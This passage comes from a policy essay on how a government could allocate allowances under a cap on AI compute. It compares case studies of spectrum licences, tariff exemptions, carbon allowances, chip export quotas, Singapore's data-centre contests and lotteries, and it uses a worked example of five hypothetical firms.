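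It is weaker evidence for published scores, because the scores decided very little. Of the five applicants that passed the first stage, four promised to cover nearly everyone by the end of 2003 and received the maximum of 3,977 points. The fifth, Telenordia, promised to cover 98% of the population and received 3,940. If Telenordia had promised as much as the others, five applicants would have tied for four licences, and Hultén and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the regulator would then have done. Officials excluded Telia in the first stage, which relied on their judgement. Telia complained that they had used information from outside consultants without giving it a chance to respond.

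Three losing applicants appealed, but a court upheld the regulator's decision in June 2001, six months after it was made. The court thought that the method for comparing applicants' coverage maps seemed "unscientific" but was acceptable in this case, and that some of the contest's rules should have been in a law or regulation. Telenordia's board noted the criticism but accepted the ruling, according to Telenor, a part-owner of the company. The dispute ended quickly for one over such valuable licences, and the winners could start building.

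But the winners didn't build as fast as they had promised. HI3G had planned to spend 36.9 billion kronor, more than five times as much as Telia had planned, and to put up about 700 base stations a month. The regulator had not treated such plans as a problem. Larsson (2008) found in *Non-Legal Aspects of Legally Controlled Decision-Making* that the operators took twice as long as agreed to reach the promised coverage. The regulator could have imposed sanctions but never did. Orange, another winner, decided not to offer 3G in Sweden. It agreed to sell its licence to a company that Tele2 owned jointly with Telia's successor (*Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license*, RCR Wireless News, 2004). Telia had joined forces with Tele2 within weeks of losing the contest, so it ended up with a share in two of the four licences.

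In hindsight, Telia's cautious plan looks more realistic than the winners' plans. A contest for compute could easily have the same flaw if it gave points for promised spending on safety. Labs would promise whatever earned full marks, and a year later the authority would have to decide whether to shut down a data centre because its owner had fallen behind on that spending.

### India's cancelled licences

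Officials can influence who wins even under a first come, first served rule. In January 2008, India's telecoms department used this rule to issue 122 licences that came with 2G mobile spectrum, at a price set in 2001. The department, under the minister A. Raja, changed the process after firms had applied. It moved the deadline to a date that had already passed. On 10 January it also announced that a firm's place in the queue would depend on how quickly it met the licence conditions, which included a large payment. Applicants had only hours to meet them, though some already had their bank drafts ready.

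The licences were worth more than the firms paid. Swan Telecom, which had no mobile network, paid about 15 billion rupees (some $390 million) for its licences. Later that year, the Emirati operator Etisalat agreed to pay $900 million for new shares equal to about 45% of Swan. In 2010 India's national auditor estimated that the government might have lost up to 1.76 trillion rupees (about $39 billion) by not charging a market price. That estimate was probably too high. When the government auctioned part of the spectrum in November 2012, with a high minimum price, it raised about 94 billion rupees, far less than it had hoped. But investors had become less enthusiastic about Indian telecoms by then, so one can't tell from the auction what the licences were worth in 2008.

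In February 2012 India's Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences. It held that the process was arbitrary and that first come, first served was itself flawed, since it rewards people with access to power who learn about a sale early. Later that year, the court clarified that the constitution doesn't require auctions for every natural resource.

In the criminal case, a trial court acquitted Raja and the other defendants in December 2017 because prosecutors had failed to prove their charges. The Delhi High Court agreed in March 2024 to hear an appeal. The acquittals don't contradict the earlier result, because a process can be unfair even if nobody took a bribe. Both results matter to anyone who would build a data centre relying on an assigned allowance, because foreign companies that had bought into the licence holders lost their investments four years later, without any court finding that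 they had done something wrong.

A 2023 Indian law made auctions the normal way to assign spectrum but listed satellite services among the exceptions. The government reasoned that several satellite operators can use the same frequencies, so there is no exclusive right to sell. Reliance Jio, the country's largest mobile operator, wanted an auction, arguing that satellite internet services such as SpaceX's Starlink would compete with networks that had paid for their spectrum. The government kept to administrative assignment, and the dispute moved to the price. In May 2025 the telecoms regulator recommended charging satellite operators 4% of their revenue, plus a fee for each urban customer. The telecoms department wanted 5% and no urban fee, but in December 2025 the regulator refused to change its advice.

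In this case the rich incumbent asked for an auction, while the newcomers preferred assignment by officials. Firms probably favour whichever method they expect to win under. If a conglomerate were enthusiastic about a compute auction, that would be a reason to look closely at the auction's rules.

### Donations, tariffs and carbon allowances

Scandals show that favouritism happens but not how common it is. Fotak and colleagues tried to measure it in exemptions from the American tariffs on Chinese goods that began in 2018. Importers could request an exemption for a particular product, and the US Trade Representative, a White House office, decided each request with little outside oversight. The researchers matched 7,015 requests from listed companies with the companies' political donations in the 2016 election. The companies donated about two years before the tariffs began, so they could hardly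 have been trying to buy exemptions.

Officials approved 14.6% of the requests for tariff exemptions. A typical difference in donations to Republicans, who controlled the White House, was associated with a 3.9-point higher chance of approval. BNN Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024) puts that difference at $35,000. Donations to Democrats were associated with a 3.4-point lower chance. An approval added about $51 million to the market value of a median company, so a 3.9-point higher chance was worth roughly $2 million per request. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending raised the number of approvals from 928 to 1,022, after subtracting the requests that failed because the applicant had supported Democrats.

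The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most worrying result. A lobbyist might help a firm by presenting its case well, but that can't explain why giving money to Democrats would hurt it. An AI lab that depended on officials for its compute might reasonably decide to keep quiet about politics, or about the government's own use of AI.

Firms that give to Republicans may, however, differ from other firms in other ways that affect their chances of winning an exemption. When the researchers compared firms within the same state and industry, the results for donations held up, but the result for lobbying became statistically insignificant. The estimates for the official criteria are also puzzling. The study reports that products on a list of China's strategic industries were 67 percentage points less likely to win an exemption and almost never did. Yet its own averages show that 62% of approved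 requests were for products on the list, compared with 35% of rejected ones. The link with donations also appears when this variable is left out. A research brief from the Cato Institute adds that the findings cover only one administration.

The same administration ran a separate process for steel and aluminium, where Fotak and colleagues found no link between political spending and approval in 14,671 requests. The Commerce Department published the requests and invited objections, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Openness may have helped, but officials also approved almost 89% of the requests, so a favour was worth much less. Compute under a binding cap would be more like the Chinese tariffs, with far more applicants than winners.

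Rode studied a case even closer to compute allowances, the free carbon allowances that the British government gave to plants in the EU ETS. The government published a provisional list of each plant's allowances in January 2004, and firms then had about a year to argue for more before the final list. The national total hardly changed, so extra allowances for one firm meant fewer for others. Of 247 private firms, 47 had financial ties to at least one member of parliament, usually through gifts such as a day at the Wimbledon tennis tournament. Between the two lists, connected firms gained about 2.6 million allowances and the others lost about 2.5 million.

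With controls for industry, size and profit, a firm connected to one member of parliament received about 3.3% more than an unconnected firm with the same provisional allocation. The evidence is fragile because this estimate, which gives large emitters more weight, loses statistical significance if every firm counts equally. A simple comparison of connected and unconnected firms also becomes insignificant once the controls are added. Members of parliament didn't decide the allocations, so Rode treats ties to them as a sign of general influence.

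Rode estimates that the lobbying cost at least €137 million, by valuing the 13.7 million allowances that changed hands at €10 each and assuming that firms spent as much on lobbying as the allowances were worth. Nobody recorded what they actually spent. Some of the changes also corrected real mistakes, for example at plants that had recently expanded, and these data don't show which changes were corrections and which were favours.

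Melnick (2024), in *Domestic Politics in the European Union's Emissions Trading System*, looked for a different kind of favouritism, towards British plants in politically important places. Plants in constituencies held by the governing party received about 17% more free allowances than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Together, the British studies suggest that influence shifted allowances slightly, while the tariff study makes a stronger case that influence changed who won.

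### Safeguards for a compute authority

Fixed criteria work only if officials can't change them once they know who has applied. India's department published a queue and then redefined it, while Sweden's regulator kept to its scoring rule even when the result embarrassed the government. A legislature could write the criteria and their weights into the law that creates the cap, which would also answer the Swedish court's complaint.

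Appeals are harder to get right. In Sweden they gave the losers a hearing without delaying the networks much, but in Britain firms lobbied over the chance to contest provisional allocations. An authority could limit appeals to errors of fact and publish each one, along with any report from outside consultants, so that rivals could reply. It could also require officials to record every meeting with an applicant and make unrecorded meetings grounds for disqualification.

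Promises need a penalty that the authority will impose. It could take a deposit from each winning lab and keep the money if the lab doesn't deliver. If breaking a safety promise would save a lab $10 million and auditors catch half of all breaches, the deposit would have to be more than $20 million to deter cheating, and D doesn't have that much. The authority could instead release the allowances in monthly batches and stop if a lab fell behind, which would hurt a rich lab as much as a poor one.

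Officials could instead decide only which firms are safe enough to hold compute, and then let those firms bid. This would use officials' knowledge where bids are least informative, and they wouldn't have to guess what each firm would earn. But a firm could still gain a lot from a rival's exclusion. In the example with cash limits, suppose A fails a security inspection and is barred from the auction. The price falls from $4 million a unit to $1.6 million, and B gets 50 units instead of 20 for the same $80 million. B's profit rises from $40 million to $220 million, so it would pay a lot for evidence that A is unsafe. The authority could reduce this incentive by letting a failed firm fix its security and be inspected again before the auction.

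## Chips and data-centre capacity that governments already assign

Several governments already decide who may import AI chips or build a data centre. These permissions resemble compute allowances much more closely than radio licences or tariff exemptions do. But nearly all of these rules limit exports or building sites rather than total compute, and an American lab can buy as many chips at home as it can afford.

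### Chip quotas that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, came closest to a system of compute allowances. It let companies from the United States and 18 allies buy chips for use in those countries almost without restriction. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused chips, and every other country got a quota.

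The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) contains the details. The bureau, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, measured chips by "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Each country in the middle group could install a total of 790 million by the end of 2027, so its quota was

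*790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s*

OpenAI alone was using about 35 times as much compute at the end of 2025. But the quota was only one of several ways to get chips:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer outside the embargoed countries | 1,700 a year per buyer |
| Country quota | All other buyers in a country, together | 50,000 until the end of 2027 |
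| Country quota with a government agreement | The same buyers | Up to 100,000 |
| National authorisation | An approved company | 320,000 per country by the end of 2027 |
| Universal authorisation | An approved company from the US or an ally | 7% of its own compute in any one country |

Within a country's quota, the rule was essentially first come, first served. Officials would presume approval until the quota was full and then refuse everyone else. Each application had to include a purchase order, which would stop firms from reserving chips they didn't mean to buy but would help firms that can place large orders quickly. If the five firms competed for 100 free units this way, the total value would depend on who ordered first. If A (the conglomerate) did, it would take all the units, for a total of $400 million. If D (the start-up) and B (the leading lab) ordered before C (the smaller lab),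 the total would be $680 million. If E (the well-connected newcomer) ordered just before A, the total would be $360 million, the lowest possible.

The universal authorisation favoured large companies more directly. Google, with roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, could have put 350,000 in a single country, seven times that country's quota. A cloud company with 100,000 could have put 7,000 there. These chips didn't count against the country's quota, so Google wouldn't have reduced what local buyers could import, but it could have become their main supplier.

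A local company could instead apply for a national authorisation, which four government departments would review. Its limit rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 270,000 a year later. The bureau chose these figures to keep each company about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. Harithas (2025) argues in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that such applicants were at a disadvantage because the big cloud companies already had the security and compliance systems that the rule required. Many local firms would also have had to replace Chinese equipment.

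Newcomers had their best chance of getting chips through small orders. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of orders were this small. But an exemption for each buyer weakens a national quota. A hundred separate companies could together have bought 170,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than three times the national quota for three years. The bureau would have relied largely on buyers to certify that they were within the limit.

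The treatment of countries was crude. India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same quota as Switzerland or Yemen. Poland and the Baltic states, all close American allies, were in the middle group too. The bureau said countries in the favoured group needed safeguards against chips leaking out and an industry likely to use AI in line with American interests. It didn't publish a score for each country, so Harithas could only infer why some allies had failed.

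Harithas also complains that the quotas would shrink as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. But the smaller number of chips would have performed just as many operations, so the quotas would have shrunk only relative to the computing power everyone else had, which is still a real loss for a company trying to compete.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a dashboard of each country's quota and how much of it officials had licensed. Under the rule, the bureau would also have named every authorised company. But it planned to publish only totals for the quotas, so outsiders could not have seen which applicants it had refused.

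The rule was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The bureau formally removed most of it only in November 2026. The text therefore shows which firms officials meant to favour, but not which would have benefited in practice.

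### Negotiated quantities for the Emirates

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead of writing new quotas for every country. In May 2025 it announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). Reuters reported at the time that about a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there, such as Microsoft and Oracle.

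If the chips were GB300s, G42's share of 100,000 a year would equal about 380,000 H100s, more than the abandoned rule would have let an authorised company install by the end of 2027. The first licence was smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent for G42, equal to about 130,000 H100s, and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company.

The two governments announced the plan without publishing the full agreement or explaining how they arrived at 500,000. Companies have sometimes disclosed more than the officials who license them. Microsoft, for example, said in November 2025 that it had received licences that September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the Emirates.

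Newspapers also reported business ties between the people involved. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, who also chairs the investment firm MGX. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The families of President Trump and of Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy, helped found World Liberty. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

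The New York Times examined the chip and cryptocurrency deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The White House replied that there was no conflict of interest because Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children. World Liberty also denied any connection to the chip decision.

The timing is a reason for concern, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without the business ties. The Trump administration also had a policy reason for the agreement. Egan supports supplying chips to partners, with security conditions, because they might otherwise turn to China, and the Biden administration had already licensed some Microsoft shipments to the Emirates. The Saudi company Humain received an identical licence, which is weak evidence against a special favour for G42, though the Trump family's company also has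 property deals in Saudi Arabia.

American companies can also ask for government backing for their AI exports. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited proposals between April and June 2026. The government would consider them as they arrived and aim to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. Approved export packages receive official support, but the exporter still needs any licences the chips require.

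### Selling to China with two governments' permission

A Chinese company that wants Nvidia's better chips now needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments. The US government has tied its permission to payments. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China in return for export licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25%.

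The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government uses an import tariff to collect the money. A January 2026 proclamation put a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States, which they must do because American laboratories have to test each shipment before it goes to China.

The government receives the same fixed percentage of every approved buyer's purchase, so unlike in an auction, a buyer can't gain priority by offering more money. But like auction revenue, this share gives the government a reason to allow more sales.

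The testing requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The seller must certify that exports won't delay any American customer's order. It must also keep its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to at most half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States:

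*shipments to China ≤ ½ × shipments within the United States*

The limit therefore depends on the seller's US sales. A company that has sold a million of a chip to American customers may send 500,000 to China, while one that has sold 20,000 may send 10,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a start-up with a new design can't qualify. This works much like grandfathering among sellers, but the rule gives little guidance on which Chinese buyers should get the chips, and officials still use their judgement to decide each application.

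Nvidia had unusually good access to those officials. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July 2025, days before the company announced that the government would again license sales of its weaker chips to China. But AMD received similar assurances that month and the same 15% terms in August, so the meeting may have helped the whole industry more than it helped Nvidia compete with AMD.

Beijing has used its control over purchases of foreign chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's weaker chips and banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding. In late January 2026 Reuters reported that officials had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of the country's largest internet companies. DeepSeek also received approval, on conditions that the state planning agency was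 still settling, while other companies were waiting for approval.

The government didn't publish its criteria, each firm's quantity or a list of applicants. The reported winners are all incumbents, but they are also the companies most able to use hundreds of thousands of chips, so an auction might well have chosen three of the four.

Because two permissions are needed, the number of chips delivered also can't exceed the smaller of the two permitted totals. In late February 2026 Nvidia said that Washington had licensed only small amounts of H200s, that it had earned no revenue from them, and that it didn't know whether China would let them in. Having enough money did not guarantee a buyer chips. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, had said earlier that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips, as Egan reports.

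### The November 2026 rule and Nvidia's own limit

Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries until the United States restricted that as well. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies a large amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, which is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

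The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to import chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import after the seller files a report. The exemption may make it easier to stop chips from reaching China, but it also protects companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

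The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. Who wrote the rule matters because an applicant's friends in the White House may be more useful if decisions move closer to the president.

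Nvidia had begun rationing access before the rule appeared. In early November the Financial Times reported that the company was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026) adds that sales staff gave the instruction verbally and that it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia at first neither confirmed nor denied the report.

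A percentage limit is much easier for a large provider to meet. A company that rents 10,000 chips to Chinese customers must also rent about 10,400 to others, which is hard if it built its business around Chinese demand. A provider that already rents a million chips to other customers could add 960,000 for Chinese customers and still comply.

Later in the month, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told cloud providers they would supply nothing if any of the capacity was for Chinese customers. CNBC reported this, citing two unnamed sources, according to Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). The sellers' condition is stricter than the government's rule, which allows some Chinese use without a licence. They may want to avoid checking whether a customer has crossed the threshold.

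The limits seem to have had some effect, judging by prices. After the rule took effect, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips went up for sale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month. Earlier in November, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. As the price gap between the legal and black markets widens, buyers will pay more for permission, and smugglers will risk more to do without it. Prosecutors have charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China.

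Private rationing gives a refused customer even less protection than a discretionary licence, because a government may have to defend its decision in court, while a cloud provider that loses its supply after a phone call has little to appeal against. Nvidia also owns shares in some of the cloud companies it supplies, such as CoreWeave, so it has a reason to favour them, though nobody has shown that it used the Chinese limit to do so. Under a compute cap, a chipmaker's choice of customers could undo part of the authority's allocation, because a lab can't use its allowance if it can't get chips.

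### Singapore's contests for data-centre capacity

Singapore's limit on new data centres comes closer to a cap on total compute, though it applies only within the country. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because land was scarce and the existing ones used a growing share of the country's electricity, about 7% in 2020. When it lifted the pause in 2022, it held a contest for about 60 megawatts of new capacity. The Economic Development Board, which attracts foreign investment, ran the contest with the government's digital agency.

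Each proposed data centre had to meet an energy-efficiency standard of using no more than 0.3 megawatts for cooling and everything else for every megawatt its computers used. Officials then considered how each proposal would cut emissions, improve Singapore's international connections and support the wider economy. The last two criteria leave a lot to officials' judgement. Unlike Sweden with its 3G licences, the agencies didn't publish weights that would have let applicants calculate their own scores.

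More than 20 proposals arrived. In July 2023 the agencies provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts, a third more than they had first offered, to four applicants:

- Equinix, an American data-centre company
- GDS, a Chinese data-centre company
- Microsoft
- a partnership of AirTrunk, an Australian data-centre company, and ByteDance

All the winners were large companies or had a large partner, as one would expect when a contest rewards expensive equipment and international business. The outcome doesn't look like simple favouritism towards local firms. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, owns large stakes in Singtel and Keppel, which both run data centres, and neither won. Their case resembles Telia's defeat in Sweden, except that Telia was known to have applied. The Singaporean agencies didn't publish a list of losing applicants, so Singtel and Keppel may not have applied.

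Singapore's second round opened in December 2025 for at least 200 megawatts, with proposals due by the end of March 2026. It lowered the allowance for cooling and other overheads from 0.3 to 0.25 megawatts per megawatt of computing equipment and required at least half of a site's power to come from approved green sources. The green power requirement probably helps companies that can sign long, expensive energy contracts, because such sources are scarce in Singapore. Unlike a preference for incumbents, it also serves the purpose of the capacity limit.

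Officials in Singapore chose both Microsoft and ByteDance for data-centre sites, but a site there no longer guarantees the chips to fill it. Under the November 2026 rule, Microsoft can bring advanced chips into the country without a licence. ByteDance needs one because the United States also requires licences for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. US officials may therefore decide how much compute each company gets.

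### What refused applications would reveal

Incumbents' advantages are the easiest to see because many are written into the rules. An allowance of seven per cent of a company's compute gives Google more than a newcomer, regardless of who reviews the application. The effect of wealth is harder to judge. Rich companies won in Singapore and reportedly in China, but nobody knows whether poorer applicants had better plans. The effect of connections is also hard to judge, because the public has reports of meetings and business deals but almost no refused applications to compare with approved ones. American law generally keeps export licence applications confidential.

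Publishing the applications would reveal large biases but probably not small ones. Suppose the gap were like the one in the tariff study, 3.9 points on an approval rate of 14.6%. A researcher would need about 1,400 applications from connected firms and as many from others to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2026 rule to bring in about 100 extra applications a year, so collecting enough would take 28 years. But if connections raised the chance of approval from 20% to 60%, about two dozen applications in each group would be enough.

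Favouritism could also be worse under a general cap than in any of these cases. A company that can't import Nvidia chips may be able to buy Chinese ones, and a company that loses in Singapore can build across the border in Malaysia. Under a cap on total compute, a lab that was refused allowances would have only one legal option, which is to buy them from someone who had won some.

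## Lotteries, equal shares and internal credits

In a lottery, a rich firm can't outbid anyone, and officials don't have to judge applicants' merits. Equal shares have the same advantages and don't depend on luck. In a third method, which Google uses for its own chips, teams bid with credits that the company issues. All three methods weaken the link between a firm's money and its compute, but none removes it.

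### The FCC's lotteries for mobile licences

The FCC turned to lotteries because its hearings were too slow for the number of firms that wanted mobile-phone licences. It held hearings for the thirty largest American cities and adopted lottery rules in 1984. By 1991 it had held a draw for every rural market, according to a later FCC order.

Some firms had already prepared for hearings when the FCC switched to lotteries. Quello, an FCC commissioner, objected that they had relied on the agency's repeated assurances and had spent large sums only to "speculate in ping-pong balls". The D.C. Circuit (1987), a federal appeals court, let the FCC use lotteries for pending applications anyway, because Congress wanted to prevent excessive delay and cost.

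Entering a lottery took much less work than preparing for a hearing, so a great many people entered. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2012) puts the number of applications at nearly 400,000. According to the Los Angeles Times article *The FCC voted to speed up cellular licensing* (1985), boxes of applications lined the hallways of the FCC's headquarters during one round, and the agency had to find storage for the next batch before it could set a date. Applying was free at first and still cost only $230 in 1993. Many entrants had no plans to run a phone network. In 1989 a little-known partnership won the licence for Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and within a year sold it to Southwestern Bell, a large phone company, for about $41 million.

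Even cheap applications can add up to a large waste. Suppose a licence worth $40 million is awarded by lottery, and an application costs $1,000 to prepare. Entering is worthwhile until there are 40,000 applicants, who would together spend as much as the licence is worth. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* describes large rent-seeking expenses when the government gave licences away, after which an active resale market reassigned them anyway. If the $1,000 were a fee instead, the public would collect the money, but if firms could enter more than once, the rich ones would buy more chances.

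The FCC took an average of 720 days from application to award with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The FCC was defending its auctions when it published these figures, so it had a reason to stress the contrast.

Some draws also led to the kind of lobbying that lotteries are supposed to prevent. In several rural markets, the FCC disqualified the first winner and left the licence unresolved for years. Congress then ended the FCC's power to hold lotteries, and the agency cancelled the remaining applications but kept the $200 filing fees. RCR Wireless reported that three of the disqualified winners, which had broken limits on foreign ownership, eventually got their licences after lobbying persuaded Congress to pass a law in their favour.

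Resale can move a licence from a speculator to a phone company, but Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, warn that this may take years, especially when a buyer needs licences from many owners and one of them holds out for more. They were writing about hearings, but a lottery winner can hold out in the same way. Holdouts would probably be less of a problem for compute allowances, because a buyer can get identical units from another seller.

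### Beijing's lottery and Shanghai's auction

Beijing has rationed car licences by lottery since 2011 and forbids winners from selling them. It issued about 20,000 licences a month, and the odds of winning fell from one in ten in January 2011 to one in a hundred by the end of 2013. Shanghai auctions its licences. *Better Lucky Than Rich* (Li, 2018) compares the two methods. Because a lottery doesn't reveal what anyone would pay, Li estimated this from household surveys and from car sales in Beijing, Shanghai and two neighbouring cities that had no limit at the time.

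Li found that the lottery cost Beijing 30 billion yuan (nearly $5 billion) in 2012, mainly because many licences went to people who valued them little. An auction would have raised nearly 20 billion yuan, more than the city spent on public transport subsidies.

The lottery's one advantage was that it caused less congestion and pollution than an auction would have. Auctions give more licences to richer people, who tend to buy less efficient cars and drive them more. An earlier draft, Li (2014), valued this advantage at 7 billion yuan, against a loss of nearly 43 billion from misallocating licences, for a net loss of 36 billion. The published version lowered the net loss to 30 billion but reached the same conclusion.

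Compute could have a similar problem, as in the earlier example in which each unit that B (the leading lab) used did $3 million of harm to other people. If the harm is *h* million dollars a unit and no firm is short of cash, an auction produces a total value, minus the harm, of $(680 − 60*h*) million. A lottery without resale that gave each of the five firms about 20 units would produce $(520 − 20*h*) million. The lottery does better only if *h* is above 4, that is, if B's compute does harm worth more than two-thirds of what it earns.

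Beijing's residents also had a reason to apply before they needed a car. Liu, Li and Shen (2020) found in *The Dynamic Efficiency in Resource Allocation* that households entered the lottery on average at least four years earlier than they would have without a limit. Timing problems like this accounted for over half of the total loss. Labs would probably do the same, entering a compute lottery before they had a model to train because they couldn't count on winning later.

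People evaded the ban on resale. Daljord, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *The Black Market for Beijing License Plates*, found that the average price of a new car in Beijing jumped 23% when the lottery began, compared with about 7% in two nearby cities. Dealers hadn't raised the prices of individual models, so people were buying more expensive cars. The winners of a fair draw should resemble car buyers in general, so this suggests that some had passed their licences to wealthier people. Daljord and colleagues estimate that at least 11% of licences changed hands illegally. Transaction costs, such as the effort of finding a partner and the risk of punishment, wasted between 61% and 82% of the gains from this trade.

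Despite these costs, fewer than 10% of Beijing residents in one survey preferred an auction, and about 40% preferred a mixture. Tianjin, Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shenzhen later auctioned some licences and drew lots for the rest, according to VoxChina, a website where economists summarise their research. A government might accept some waste in exchange for a method the public considers fair.

### When a lottery with resale beats an auction

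Che and colleagues explain that a lottery can do better than an auction if winners can resell and some applicants are short of cash. The lottery gives some licences to people who value them highly but couldn't have paid for them at auction. Those winners keep their licences, while winners with less use for one sell to people who have the money.

Suppose there is one licence for every four applicants. Each applicant values a licence at somewhere between $0 and $100 and has between $0 and $100 in cash, with every amount equally likely and no link between the two. Measure prices in hundreds of dollars. In an auction, the price *p* settles where a quarter of the applicants are both willing and able to pay:

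*(1 − p)² = ¼*

This gives a price of $50. The buyers value their licences at between $50 and $100, or $75 on average.

Now suppose the government gives the licences away by lottery and allows resale at a price *r*. Three-quarters of the applicants lose the draw, and those with enough cash who value a licence at more than *r* want to buy one. Winners who value it at less than *r* want to sell. Demand equals supply when

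*¾(1 − r)² = ¼r*

The resale price is therefore about $57. Everyone who ends up with a licence values it at more than that, and their average value is about $78. The highest possible average is $87.50, so the lottery closes about a quarter of the gap between the auction's average and that maximum. Without resale, the lottery's average would be only $50.

Speculators can undo this gain. If three speculators with no use for a licence enter for every genuine applicant, they win most of the licences and sell them, and the average value falls to about $76. Che and colleagues prove that, with unrestricted resale, even the best method does no better than a market as the number of speculators grows without limit.

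They also propose that the government tax resale and use the money to pay people who stay out of the draw. If there are too many speculators to pay off, a temporary ban on resale works better. Suppose an authority holds a draw for one-year allowances, charges winners $1 million a unit, and knows that a full year's allowance would resell for $4 million. If winners can't sell for the first nine months, they have only a quarter of the year left to sell, worth about $1 million, so a speculator gains nothing. The drawback is that winners who make poor use of their allowances also have to keep them for nine months.

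### Twenty units each

Suppose the authority divides the 100 units equally, so each of the five firms gets 20. If the law forbids resale, the total value is $520 million. If it allows resale and nobody can borrow, the price is $4 million a unit:

| Firm | Equal share | Units used after resale | Received (+) or paid (−) for allowances ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the conglomerate | 20 | 5 | +60 |
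| B, the leading lab | 20 | 40 | −80 |
| C, the smaller lab | 20 | 30 | −40 |
| D, the start-up | 20 | 25 | −20 |
| E, the newcomer | 20 | 0 | +80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The total rises to $635 million, compared with $475 million under the auction, $575 million under grandfathering with resale and $607 million under benchmarking with resale. Equal shares produce a higher total than grandfathering mainly because D starts with 20 free units instead of 5.

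This ranking depends on the cash limits. If every firm could borrow, all of these methods would reach $680 million. If only D could borrow, the auction would produce $600 million and equal shares $660 million. The auction's revenue also avoids about $130 million of damage from taxes. That is less than equal shares' $160 million advantage when nobody can borrow, but more than their $60 million advantage when only D can.

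E makes $80 million without running a single chip, which would tempt others to apply. Each extra unit in everyone's share lets B, C and D use a unit more, which A would otherwise have used. These three units earn $2 million, $1 million and $5 million more than they would at A, or $8 million in all. If each applicant gets *s* units, the total value is therefore

*475 + 8s*

If one sham company applies, everyone's share falls to 16.7 units and the total falls to $608 million, which nearly eliminates the advantage over an auction once the damage from taxes is included. With 100 applicants, each gets one unit and the total is $483 million, hardly more than in the auction. But E and the 95 sham companies collect $384 million that an auction would have raised for the public.

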